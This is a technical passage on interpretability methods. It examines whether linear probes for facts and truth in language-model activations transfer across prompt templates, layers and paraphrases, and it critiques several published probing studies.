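Here μ is the average for the set of statements, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G corresponds to the fact part, with truth replacing the fact. The direction t_P reverses under negation and corresponds to the interaction. They estimated both directions by least squares on all but one topic and tested them on affirmative and negated statements from the remaining topic. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements in both forms, while t_P separated the affirmative statements but misclassified almost all the negated ones.

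Bürger and his co-authors centred each set of statements separately, so these results concern the directions, not the threshold. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) also found a reversal, with an ordinary logistic probe trained on affirmative statements scoring an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in some layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Negation is a harder test than rewording, though, because it changes what a sentence claims.

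### The transfer matrix

With several templates, the researcher can train a probe on each one and test it on all of them. The results form a matrix with one row per training template and one column per test template. Suppose, for example, that magnesium has the average activations below in three templates, aluminium has the same averages with opposite signs, and each number has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first number changes sign between A and B, while the second encodes the element the same way in all three templates.

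| Trained on | Magnesium's average | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 100% | 0% | 74% |
| B | (−3, 1) | 0% | 100% | 74% |
| C | (0, 1) | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The matrix is asymmetric because the probe from A relies mainly on the first number, which is only noise in C, while the probe from C relies on the second number, which works in all three templates. The six off-diagonal entries average 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though they include two complete reversals and two nearly perfect transfers.

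Each diagonal entry shows how well a probe can do when it trains on the test template itself, so it is the baseline for the other entries in its column. Diagonal entries need test sentences that the probe has not seen. A fixed English template provides only one sentence per fact, so the test sentences must be about new facts, and the label must be one that multiple facts share.

A related test is to train a probe on all the templates except one, then measure its accuracy on the one left out. The result can depend heavily on the type of probe. If the researcher leaves out B, the difference of means over A and C is (3, 2), and a probe that uses this direction gets 0% accuracy on B. LDA trained on the same sentences gets 86%, because it gives less weight to the first number.

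### Comparing the directions of probes

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. The cosine is easy to calculate, but it counts all dimensions equally, including those in which activations hardly vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, weight it by the covariance Σ of the test activations instead:

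cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A · Σw_B / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test sentences. For example, if the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the first dimension has a variance of 1 and the second 0.01, the ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests nearly opposite probes. The weighted cosine is 0.83, because the dimension on which they disagree barely affects their scores.

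Ying and colleagues trained probes for several kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B, then used the weighted and ordinary cosines between probes to predict each probe's AUROC on the other datasets. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The close relationship with the weighted cosine is expected, because a probe trained on the test dataset separates it almost perfectly, and any probe whose scores agree with that probe's scores will also do well. A low ordinary cosine between two templates' probes is therefore weak evidence that the model encodes the fact differently in the two templates.

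### Cross-condition generalisation in neuroscience

Neuroscientists use the same approach to test cross-condition generalisation. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, named the measure cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP). They recorded 1,378 neurons while two monkeys viewed one of four images and either released a button or kept holding it. From time to time, the correct response to every image changed without warning. The four images and two sets of rules made eight conditions, each of which corresponds to one pairing of fact and template.

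There are 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two groups of four, and each division is a variable that a decoder might read. Bernardi and colleagues calculated the CCGP by training a linear decoder on some conditions from each group, testing it on the remaining ones, and averaging over the possible choices of training conditions. Just after the image appeared, a decoder trained on all the conditions could use activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex to identify which rules applied with an accuracy of about 0.9, but the CCGP was at chance.

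They found an even wider gap in an artificial network trained to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even, and whether they were above 4. A decoder could read nearly all 35 divisions of the digits from the last hidden layer almost perfectly, including arbitrary ones, but only the two that the network had learned to report had a CCGP significantly above chance. In a space with many dimensions, a decoder can therefore be accurate within familiar conditions even when the division it reads is arbitrary.

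In the monkeys, the CCGP for the current rules was also lower before mistakes than before correct responses in all three brain areas, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not differ significantly. CCGP was therefore more closely related to behaviour than decoding accuracy was, but this correlation doesn't establish that the shared direction caused the correct responses.

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave Llama and Qwen models a text version of this task, with invented words such as "baf" in place of the images. They trained a decoder to identify the current rules from activations for one pair of words and tested it on another pair. They also calculated the parallelism score, which Bernardi and colleagues introduced alongside the CCGP. This score is the average cosine between the directions that separate the two values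 of a variable in different conditions. For templates, each direction would be the difference between magnesium and aluminium in one template.

In sessions where a model worked out from one mistake that all the rules had changed, ordinary decoding accuracy for the rules was 0.862, the CCGP was 0.850 and the parallelism score was 0.495. In the other sessions, they were 0.788, 0.754 and 0.407. The parallelism score is an average cosine, and a cosine of about 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so directions can differ considerably and still allow a probe to transfer with little loss of accuracy. The identity of the invented word had a CCGP of 0.99 in both kinds of session, but the model had just read that word, so this score may reflect little more than the word's embedding.

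### Finding a direction that several templates share

In the three-template example, the probe trained on A fails completely on B, although the second number encodes the element the same way in both. The probe relies more on the first number, which separates the elements better in A. When the researcher trains on A and B together, the first number no longer predicts the element. The difference of means becomes (0, 2), and accuracy is 98% in all three templates.

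Marks and Tegmark applied this reasoning to truth probes by adding negated statements to the training set, so that features whose relation to truth reverses under negation would cancel out. Ying and colleagues found that probes for ordinary factual truth did little better than chance at detecting when a model changed its answer to agree with the user, but one probe trained on all their datasets worked well on all of them. As in Jayabahu's experiment with the secret bit, the first probes had missed a direction that transferred.

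However, a probe's success on the training templates doesn't prove that they share a direction. Suppose five templates encode the element along five separate directions at right angles to one another, which is easily possible in a space with thousands of dimensions. Adding the five directions produces a probe that works in all five templates. But if a sixth template used its own direction, at right angles to the others, the probe would do no better than chance on it. Only testing on a template left out of training can distinguish separate directions from a shared one.

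More training templates make it easier to find a shared direction if there is one. Suppose the difference between two elements in each template consists of a shared part and a part three times as long that is peculiar to the template and at right angles to everything else. Averaging over T templates keeps the shared part at full length but shrinks the peculiar parts to 3/√T of that length. With noise as in the matrix above, no shift in the threshold, and enough sentences to estimate the averages precisely, the difference of means has these accuracies on a new template:

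| Training templates | Cosine with the shared direction | Accuracy on a new template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 74% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 88% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 97% |

If there were no shared part, accuracy on a new template would stay at 50% no matter how many training templates the researcher added. Plotting accuracy on left-out templates against the number of training templates can therefore help show whether a shared direction does not exist or the probe has not found it yet. The calculation assumes that each template's peculiarities are unrelated to those of the others. If twenty templates all put the source first, they share that order as well as the fact, and a probe trained on them could still fail when the source comes last.

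## How the result changes from early to late layers

Researchers can run any of these tests at every layer, and the result often changes with depth. *Do Llamas understand the periodic table?* (Lei and Cooper, 2025) traces facts about chemical elements through the layers of three Llama models. It is the published version of the study that supplied the magnesium prompts.

They used the first 50 elements, because Llama 7B sometimes produced incorrect facts about heavier ones. Half of their 22 templates are continuation prompts, where the number should come next, and the other half are questions. For every prompt, they recorded the last token's activation after each layer.

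### From template clusters to element clusters

To see how the activations group, Lei and Cooper took the 550 continuation prompts about atomic number and kept 50 principal components at each layer. They then plotted the result with t-SNE, a method for drawing many-dimensional data in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, the plots showed these patterns:

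| Layer | How the activations group |
|---|---|
| 1 | By template, with all 50 elements in each cluster |
| 50 | By element, with all 11 templates in each tight cluster |
| 80 | Still by element, but with more spread inside each cluster |

t-SNE plots depend on the chosen settings, and Lei and Cooper present theirs only as an illustration. The method also distorts larger distances, so the plots can't show how much of the template's effect remains at layer 50.

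At the last token, activations in the first layer almost inevitably group by template. Each template ends in the same word for all 50 elements, and attention has had only one chance to bring in information from the element's name. The reverse is true at the source token, because its embedding identifies the source from the start. Behnia and colleagues examined that token and found grouping by fact at every layer of their small models.

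*Model Internal Sleuthing* tested linear probes at a word's own token in 25 larger models. The probes identified the word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers. Accuracy then declined with depth, from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-Large but much less in Pythia-6.9B. Nonlinear classifiers lost less accuracy, so part of the decline comes from a change in how the models encode the word, not from a loss of information. A word's identity is therefore easiest to read in early layers at its own token, whereas at the end of a prompt it can be read only after attention has carried it there.

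### Reading numbers and categories

Lei and Cooper trained two kinds of linear probe on the continuation prompts, one that estimated an attribute as a number and one that chose a category. Some attributes allow both, such as an element's group (its column in the periodic table) and period (its row).

The numerical probes had a high R² in the middle layers, sometimes higher than in the final ones. The category probes could already separate metals from non-metals in the middle layers, but for finer categories they did much better at the end:

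| Attribute | Accuracy in middle layers | Accuracy in final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Period | About 0.7 | About 1.0 |
| Group | About 0.6 | About 1.0 |

R² can be high even when many of the predicted categories are wrong. Suppose a probe estimates groups spread evenly from 1 to 18, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Its R² is 0.96, but rounding the estimate gives the correct group only about 38% of the time. In the middle layer that Lei and Cooper examined in the 70B model, most wrong categories were close to the right ones.

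They suggest that the middle layers encode attributes as continuous quantities and that later layers sharpen the boundaries because the model must output a specific token. Two other results fit this explanation. When they applied the model's output step to earlier layers (the logit lens), the correct number ranked highly only in the later layers. Llama 2 7B, which splits "12" into "1" and "2", scored below 0.4 when the probe classified groups as categories, compared with over 0.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. The two models did about equally well when the probe estimated the group as a number.

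### Whether the same element was in training and test

Lei and Cooper used five-fold cross-validation, which trains a probe on four fifths of the activations and tests it on the rest. They do not say whether they kept all the prompts about one element in the same fold.

If they divided the 550 activations at random, the training set would contain, on average, eight of the ten other prompts about each test prompt's element. A probe could then memorise a number for each element, as in the earlier example of cities and continents. A high R² would show that the activations identify the element consistently across the 11 templates, but not that they encode the size of its atomic number. The plotted random baseline would reveal this memorisation only if it assigned each element a single random number for all 11 templates.

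In the category results, the probe identified an element's group with an accuracy of about 0.6. If each element's prompts form a tight cluster in the middle layers and most of those prompts were in the training set, the accuracy should have been almost perfect. Whole elements may have been held out instead, although a probe with a strong penalty on large weights could also underfit.

The probes were tested only on templates they had been trained on, so the scores measure how well the probes can read the attributes at each layer, not whether a probe transfers to new templates.

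### Questions and continuations grow apart

Lei and Cooper next compared the R² of numerical probes on continuation prompts and on questions, from 60% of the way through each model to the end. The advantage of continuation prompts grew significantly over these layers in 12 of 15 cases, which covered three models and five attributes. The median Mann–Kendall τ, which is 1 if the gap is larger at every later layer and 0 if it has no trend, was 0.55. The gap grew more slowly in the larger models.

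The significance tests probably overstate the evidence. Each layer adds to the activation it receives, so neighbouring layers share much of the same random error, but the standard Mann–Kendall test treats them as independent. Lei and Cooper corrected for running 15 tests, but not for this dependence. It is still informative that 12 of the 15 cases trend in the same direction, though the cases share the same elements and templates.

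In late layers, the number becomes clearer after "Mg's atomic number is" but harder to read after a question. This could be because the model is preparing the next word, which is the number in the first case and "The" in the second. A lower score at the question mark doesn't mean that the model has lost the fact, because it can keep the information at earlier positions or recall it again when it needs the number later in its answer.

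### Attributes the prompt does not mention

The t-SNE plots use prompts about the atomic number only, but chemically similar elements also lie close together in the middle layers. By the final layer, the clusters by group and by category are less coherent.

To measure this, Lei and Cooper trained probes to read an attribute from three kinds of activation. For an element's group, these would be:

- *matching*: the end of a prompt that asks for the group
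- *non-matching*: the end of a prompt that asks for a different attribute
- *no mention*: the element's name, before the prompt has mentioned any attribute

In the early layers, the name gave the best results. Halfway through the models, the non-matching prompts did better than the name, so asking about another attribute seems to have made the unmentioned one easier to read. Beyond 60% depth, the matching prompts did best and the non-matching ones worst, and the gap between them widened significantly in 14 of 15 cases.

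How the folds were divided also matters here. A probe that identifies the element and has memorised its group could score well on all three kinds of activation. In the no-mention condition, two prompts with identical wording up to and including the name have the same activation at the name, so a random split could put copies of one activation in both the training and test sets.

Lei and Cooper avoided this problem in another experiment by using a single template, so each element had only one activation per attribute, and none of the test elements had been used to fit the map. They reduced the activations to 20 principal components and fitted a linear map from one attribute's activations to another's. The map worked well in the early layers, but both prompts contained the same element name, so this is weak evidence that the model represents chemistry. The map's R² peaked again in the middle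 layers, then declined towards the end. The later peak is better evidence that related attributes share a structure, although the repeated name may still contribute to it.

### Replacing an activation at layer 20

Lei and Cooper also tested whether the model uses such a structure. They hypothesised that it arranges elements along a spiral, with atomic number increasing along its length and one turn for every 18 groups. For each element in turn, they built an activation from its place on the spiral and the activations of the other elements:

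1. They gave every element the coordinates (r cos θ, r sin θ, r), where r is the atomic number and θ an angle that represents the group.
2. They reduced the activations to 30 principal components and, leaving out the target element, fitted a linear map W from the components to the coordinates.
3. They started from the average of the other elements' activations and moved it by W⁺(f₀ − z). Here f₀ is the target's place on the spiral, z is the place that W assigns to the average, and W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, which finds the smallest change that produces the required movement.
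4. They converted the result back to a full activation and gave the model the prompt "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element". At layer 20, they replaced the activation at the final word, "element", with the constructed one.

The replacement contains nothing specific to the target except three coordinates. Lei and Cooper tried other arrangements as well and counted how often the model's answer was within 2 of the correct atomic number:

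| Arrangement | Within 2 of the correct number |
|---|---|
| Straight line (r) | 38% |
| Flat spiral (r cos θ, r sin θ) | 40% |
| Spiral of constant width (cos θ, sin θ, r) | 70% |
| Widening spiral (r cos θ, r sin θ, r) | 72% |
| Spiral with shuffled angles | 20% |
| Straight line with shuffled atomic numbers | 10% |
| Widening spiral, prompts about ordinary numbers | 48% |

Always answering 25 would also be within 2 for 10% of the elements, so shuffling the atomic numbers removed all useful information. The shuffled angles are a more specific control. Adding the correct angles to the straight line raised the result from 38% to 70%, while adding shuffled ones lowered it from 38% to 20%. The model's answer therefore depends on the group as well as the position along the line.

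The control with ordinary numbers is less decisive. It scores 48%, well below 72% but above the 38% for elements on a straight line. The spiral includes the number itself as a coordinate, so a model that represents only numerical size could get some answers right.

Errors from the replacement fell through the early layers, levelled off by layer 20 and rose sharply after layer 30, when the model began to produce words instead of numbers. Lei and Cooper suggest that the activations at the other positions had by then largely determined the output, so the late failures don't show that the spiral has disappeared. The test supports a shared structure across elements, but it used only one prompt, so it doesn't show whether that structure is the same in other templates.

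### Rewording the question about a sentence

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) kept the sentence the same and reworded the question about it. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B whether statements were true, allowing the answers True/False, Valid/Invalid or Yes/No. They also asked, in English, Italian, Spanish or Chinese, which language a sentence was in. For each version of the question, they trained a linear probe to predict the model's answer from its activation for the sentence alone.

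| Change to the question | Llama-3.1 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth question reworded | Little effect at any layer | Large differences, especially in early layers |
| Language question translated | Scores 6.7 points lower for Italian | Scores 12.5 points lower on average for Spanish and Italian, at all layers |

Valer and colleagues conclude that the effect of wording fades with depth in Gemma-2, whose middle layers may represent truth more abstractly, and that wording has no effect in any layer of Llama-3.1. The results for the truth question support this. For the language question, the effect does not fade in the same way in Gemma-2, and wording has a small effect in Llama-3.1.

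The result is also limited evidence of template invariance, because the probe reads the activation for a sentence without the question. That activation is the same for every version of the question, and only the answers the probe has to predict differ. If Gemma-2 tends to answer "Yes" to certain kinds of sentence, for example, that tendency may be harder to predict from an early layer than its True/False answers are. The experiment shows that answers to differently worded questions become about equally readable from Gemma-2's middle layers, but not that the wording of a fact fades from the activations.

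### Directions that ignore paraphrase

*Invariant Features in Language Models* varied the wording of the input itself. The researchers generated paraphrases of a sentence and sentences with a different meaning. A paraphrase of "What is the official language of France?" is "Which language holds official status in France?", and one of the changed versions asks about the national currency. At each layer, they looked for directions v with a large value of

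λ(v) = average squared change along v when the meaning changes / (average squared change along v when only the wording changes + ε)

The small constant ε keeps the denominator above zero. A direction with a large λ responds to meaning and largely ignores wording.

The largest values of λ generally rose with depth, but part of that rise may come from larger activations rather than from meaning. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer. The researchers found the directions from ten paraphrases per sentence, which can vary along at most ten of several thousand dimensions. In all other directions, the denominator of λ is just ε, so doubling every activation makes λ four times as large.

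The researchers therefore divided the values at each layer by their total before choosing layers, and found the strongest separation in the middle to late ones. Their layer-by-layer plot covers one group of sentences in one Llama model, although the study includes nine models. They expect the best layers to differ between models and even between groups of sentences, so the plot is only an example of where the separation can occur.

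### Wording, meaning and the next word

Many of these results fit a three-stage account in which early layers process the wording, middle layers represent the meaning, and late layers prepare the next word. At the end of a prompt, the middle layers have gathered information from the whole sentence but have not yet specialised in one continuation. This could explain why several studies that Lei and Cooper review, including *Layer by Layer* (Skean and colleagues, 2025), found that middle layers often provide the most useful representations for other tasks.

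Valer and colleagues found a similar order in Llama-3.1. Probes could predict the model's answers about language and tense from early layers, but predicted its answers about truth and subjectivity best from middle layers. The subjectivity result needs careful interpretation because the probe was predicting Llama's own answers, which were often wrong and no more accurate overall than always choosing the most common label. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) reports that arrangements resembling human perception of colour, pitch, taste and emotion also appear at some depths and fade at others.

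The middle layers still retain information about the wording. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, linear probes for a word's grammatical form, such as its tense or number, had an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer in most of the languages tested. A fact may therefore become easier to decode in the middle layers without the grammar around it becoming harder to decode.

The stages also need not occur in consecutive layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for the smallest set of layers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B need to compute an attribute from an entity's activations. The necessary layers often had gaps between them. A probe would not reveal these gaps, because a layer that contributes nothing to a fact still passes on what earlier layers added. A smooth rise in probe accuracy therefore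 does not mean that every layer in that range helps retrieve the fact.

The account works best for the last token of a prompt. A researcher who analyzes the source token instead may conclude that the same model represents facts in much earlier layers.

### How a depth curve can mislead

**A fixed number of components.** The distortion described earlier, from using the same k at every layer, can be large. If each component holds 10% less variance than the one before it, the first 30 hold 96% of the total. If each holds only 1% less, the first 30 hold 26%. The replacement experiment on elements is fairly safe from this problem, because about 50 activations span so few dimensions that 30 components hold most of the variance.

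A probe's penalty on large weights also affects layers differently because their activations differ in scale. If one layer's activations are ten times as long as another's, its probe needs weights only a tenth as large to produce the same scores, so the penalty λ|w|² is a hundredth as large.

Suppose two layers encode atomic number perfectly along one direction, and a researcher trains a ridge probe with λ = 1 on 440 sentences. If the variance along that direction is v, the penalty shrinks the weight to 440v / (440v + 1) of its correct value:

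| Layer | Variance v | Weight, as a share of the correct value | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.001 | 31% | 0.52 |
| Late | 0.1 | 98% | 1.00 |

The curve would rise steeply even though both layers contain the same information. Support vector machines also penalise large weights, so if Lei and Cooper did not rescale the activations, this effect may account for some of the late improvement in their category probes. The opposite can happen with noisy data, where a penalty that suits an early layer may be too weak to prevent overfitting in a late one. Rescaling each layer to the same average length removes the overall difference in scale, and choosing the penalty separately for each layer corrects for most of the differences that remain.

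Testing every layer and reporting the best one tends to overestimate the result. Suppose the probes have learned nothing, and their accuracy on 100 test sentences varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 32 independent layers would average about 60%, and the best of 80 about 62%. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real bias is smaller, but it still inflates scores more for models with more layers. The same random variation can move the peak, so a difference of a few layers between two models may be due to chance. Plotting accuracy across all layers with its uncertainty makes chance peaks easier to spot, and choosing the layer on separate data removes the bias from the reported score.

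## Whether truth probes survive rewording

Much of the evidence on how wording affects hidden layers comes from probes that detect whether a statement is true, not which fact it concerns. "The atomic number of Mg is 12" and "The atomic number of Mg is 13" concern the same fact, but a truth probe has to classify the first as true and the second as false. "Mg does not have atomic number 12" is false even though it names the element and its correct atomic number. Negating a statement therefore has to change a representation of its truth, but could leave a representation of the fact unchanged.

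To judge a statement about an element's atomic number, a model has to recall the correct number and compare it with the one in the statement. Pairing magnesium and aluminium with the numbers 12 and 13 in all four ways gives two true statements and two false ones, with each element and each number appearing once in a true statement and once in a false one. If the final activation were just a vector for the element plus a vector for the number, the true and false statements would have the same average activation, and no linear probe could separate them. A linear truth probe that works on a balanced set is therefore better evidence of recall than a probe for the element, which can succeed by using the name's embedding. But true statements tend to end in more predictable words, so the truth probe may be detecting predictability.

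A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have recalled "12" at the element's name without comparing it with the number in the text, or it may store the result at a token the probe does not read.

Most of the evidence comes from truth probes because almost any claim can be labelled true or false. Researchers can therefore pool thousands of statements on unrelated topics into one labelled dataset and test a probe on new facts and new templates.

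In 2023, Marks and Tegmark plotted the first two principal components of LLaMA-2 activations, and true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. Each of their simplest datasets used a single sentence pattern, so template differences could not dominate the leading components as they can in a mixed dataset. Probes trained on one dataset often worked on others, and adding negated statements to the training data helped, but performance dropped on data less like the training set. A new dataset usually changed both the topic and the sentence pattern, so these results don't show how much rewording alone lowers performance.

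### Truth becomes harder to read in altered text

Haller and colleagues kept the subject fixed and altered the text. They used ten models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets. One, called True-False, consists of simple statements. The other three (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA) consist of questions, which the researchers joined to a correct or an incorrect answer. They then altered every item in five ways:

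- one to five random typos
- stray punctuation marks, from one every 25 characters to one every 5
- negation, with the true and false labels swapped
- clauses reordered to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*
- machine translation into French and Spanish

For each version, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the final token's activation. They also used a method that doesn't read activations, in which they showed the model six examples, asked it whether the statement was correct, and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

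To put the alterations on one scale, they computed the perplexity of each text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is high when the model gives the tokens low probability, so it should indicate how much a text differs from the training data. Haller and colleagues checked this on an OLMo model, whose training data is public. Across versions of the True-False dataset, average perplexity correlated at −0.69 with how often the text's six-word sequences occurred in the training data. Frequency therefore accounts for just under half of the variation in perplexity.

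On the original True-False statements, all three methods gave Llama-3.1-8B an AUROC of at least 0.96. As perplexity rose, the AUROC fell. The table gives the slope of that decline for the linear probe in five of the models:

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.98 | −2.14 | −1.42 | −3.35 |
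| OLMo-2-13B | −0.69 | −0.52 | −0.56 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All 32 slopes for the eight Llama and OLMo models are negative, although five are less than two standard errors from zero. Performance also declined in most cases for the method that asks the model directly. When the researchers kept only the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly, the AUROC started higher but fell at least as steeply, so the decline was not limited to questions the model got wrong.

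The size of a slope is less informative than its sign. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but a slope standardised in both variables would be a correlation and could not go below −1. If the slope depends on each model's own perplexity scale, a model whose perplexity rises less will have a steeper slope for the same drop in AUROC. For example, if two models both lose 20 points of AUROC while perplexity rises by 40 in one and by 10 in the other, their slopes are −0.5 and −2 points per unit of perplexity. Larger models usually assign text lower perplexity, so the steep slopes for the 70B model may not mean that its representations are more fragile.

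A flat slope can also be misleading. The linear probe's slope was exactly zero for Gemma-3-4B on all four datasets, with a standard error of zero. A probe that had learned nothing, even from the original text, would give the same result. Among the MMLU subjects, virology had one of the flattest slopes for the small neural network (−0.05), but its AUROC started at only 0.59, close to the chance level of 0.5, so it had little room to fall. World history started at 0.83 and had a slope of −2.04.

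### What perplexity leaves out

The results for individual alterations show that perplexity doesn't isolate the effect of wording. For typos, stray punctuation and reordered clauses, AUROC on True-False fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation hardly raised perplexity, but it lowered AUROC more than that small rise would predict. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the two activation probes.

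Some of the alterations may also have changed the statement's meaning. A single typo can turn "Mg" into "Mn", the symbol for manganese, and "The atomic number of Mn is 12" is false even though it is still labeled true. This is less likely in longer texts, where a few typos affect a smaller share of the words. Reordering puts a different word at the end of the sentence, where the probe takes its input, and this could cause part of the loss.

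Haller and colleagues chose the probe's layer for each dataset using the original text and kept that layer for every altered version. If unfamiliar text takes more layers to process, the best layer for it may come later, and keeping the original layer would then exaggerate the drop in probe performance.

Random alterations also scatter the activations within each class, so a probe needs more statements to find the direction that separates true from false. A retrained probe can therefore do worse even when that direction is intact. Applying the probe trained on the original text to the altered text would help to show whether the direction has changed. If that probe did about as well as the retrained one, the direction would have survived, and scatter would be the more likely cause of the drop in performance.

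Haller and colleagues chose not to run that transfer test because they wanted to study the model rather than one trained probe. Their results therefore concern how readable truth is in the model's hidden layers, and don't show whether a trained probe transfers to new wording.

### A causal question in five templates

*Causal Tongue-Tie* directly tests whether a probe transfers between templates. It uses the 80 questions described earlier from the CLadder benchmark, in which the text contradicts common sense. The frozen probe got nearly all of them right, although the eight models answered only 35% to 52.5% correctly. Probes trained on arbitrary labels averaged 64% to 69%.

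This probe detects whether the text supports the direction of cause and effect that the question asks about, rather than truth in general. Each question is paired with one that swaps cause and effect, and according to the paper, this label is partly tied to the form of the question. The answer is also in the prompt, so the model does not need to recall a fact from training.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers rewrote the 80 questions in five templates: the original, a shorter version, a passive version, a Chinese version and an indirect question. They read the last token at layer 16, trained a probe on each template and applied it to the other four. The diagonal gives the accuracy of each template's probe on questions held out from its training:

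| Trained on | Original | Short | Passive | Chinese | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.963 | 0.956 | 0.838 | 0.688 | 0.781 |
| Short | 0.838 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| Passive | 0.500 | 0.631 | 0.981 | 0.500 | 0.938 |
| Chinese | 0.550 | 0.806 | 0.562 | 0.975 | 0.569 |
| Indirect | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.750 | 0.450 | 0.981 |

Each probe is almost perfect on the template it was trained on, but the average score across the 20 pairings of different training and test templates is 0.672. The Chinese template explains only part of the drop, since the average among the four English templates is still 0.717. The low scores are more striking because the test questions are reworded training questions, so a probe could have benefited from memorising the names in them.

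The matrix is also asymmetric. The probe trained on the original template scores 0.838 on passive questions, but the probe trained on passive questions scores 0.500 on the original template.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* concludes that the probe's direction depends on the template and that no single direction works across all five. The matrix supports the first claim better than the second, because each probe was trained on only one template. Training on four templates and testing on the fifth would be a better test for a shared direction.

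Some of the worst transfer scores may be due to a misplaced threshold rather than a poor probe direction. Four of the 20 scores are exactly 0.500. The 160 prompts (80 questions and their partners) are split evenly between the two labels, so a probe that always gives the same answer scores exactly 0.500. Random guessing would do so only about 6% of the time. A probe could give constant answers if the new template shifted all the activations to one side of the threshold. It may still rank the prompts correctly in these cases, but the paper reports accuracy and not AUROC, which would test this.

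Layer 16 may also be a poor place to look for a shared direction. In a separate test, the researchers trained a probe on CLadder's commonsense questions and applied it to two sets of questions from CounterBench, a benchmark that replaces real causes and effects with nonsense words. Accuracy was 0.506 and 0.606 at layer 16, but 0.844 and 0.913 at layer 24. The researchers chose layer 24 after seeing the transfer results, so its scores are somewhat optimistic, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The five-template matrix might look quite different at layer 24.

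In another test, on Qwen2.5-14B, the researchers wrote two kinds of question with matching surface wording. In one kind the first event causes the second, and in the other both events have a common cause. A probe trained without either kind was right on only 8.3% of the direct-cause questions, although the model answered them all correctly. All of those questions have the same correct answer, so a shifted threshold could explain this result too.

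The evidence on whether the model uses the direction is mixed. At layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for a question and its reversed partner, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But changing only the activation's position along the direction barely affected the answers. Replacing the whole activation with one from a commonsense question the model had answered correctly fixed 24 of 42 wrong answers, compared with 13 of 42 when the replacement came from a random question.

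That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. Layer 27 is the model's final block, so the next word depends only on the activation that the researchers replaced. Copying in the activation from another question therefore copies that question's answer, and 24 of 42 is how often that answer was also correct for the new question.

### Two paraphrase tests with opposite results

Two 2026 studies tested probes on paraphrases. One found a small loss and the other an almost total loss, but neither result is strong evidence of how rewording affects probes.

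Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, made two copies of each of five models and fine-tuned one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. A linear probe then had to tell from an activation, averaged over all tokens, which copy had produced it. The AUROC was 0.9997 or higher in every model, and in four of the five it reached 1.000 within the first three layers. On reworded questions it fell to between 0.52 and 0.59:

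| Model | Words replaced | Sentence restructured | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.587 | 0.593 | 0.579 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.529 | 0.530 | 0.524 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.553 | 0.562 | 0.544 |

Gemma-2-2B, which Zolfaghari trained three times, scored between 0.55 and 0.57.

Two results count against Zolfaghari's conclusion that the direction is tied to the phrasing of the training questions. First, the same probes transferred from the TruthfulQA questions to MMLU, a set of exam questions on other subjects, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 in four models and 0.913 in Pythia. MMLU is also worded differently from the training questions, so it is hard to see why a paraphrase would do so much more damage. Second, the kind of paraphrase made almost no difference. If wording were the cause, replacing a few words should do less damage than restructuring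 the whole sentence.

A change in the models is a plausible explanation. Zolfaghari reports that the copies used for the paraphrase test may have had different fine-tuning settings from those in the main experiment, because the original computing environment was lost. A probe distinguished even two copies fine-tuned on random data, unrelated to whether the answers were correct, with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. A direction that separates one pair of copies may therefore fail on another pair, even with identical questions. The paper gives no score for the new copies on the original wording, so the size of the paraphrase effect is unknown.

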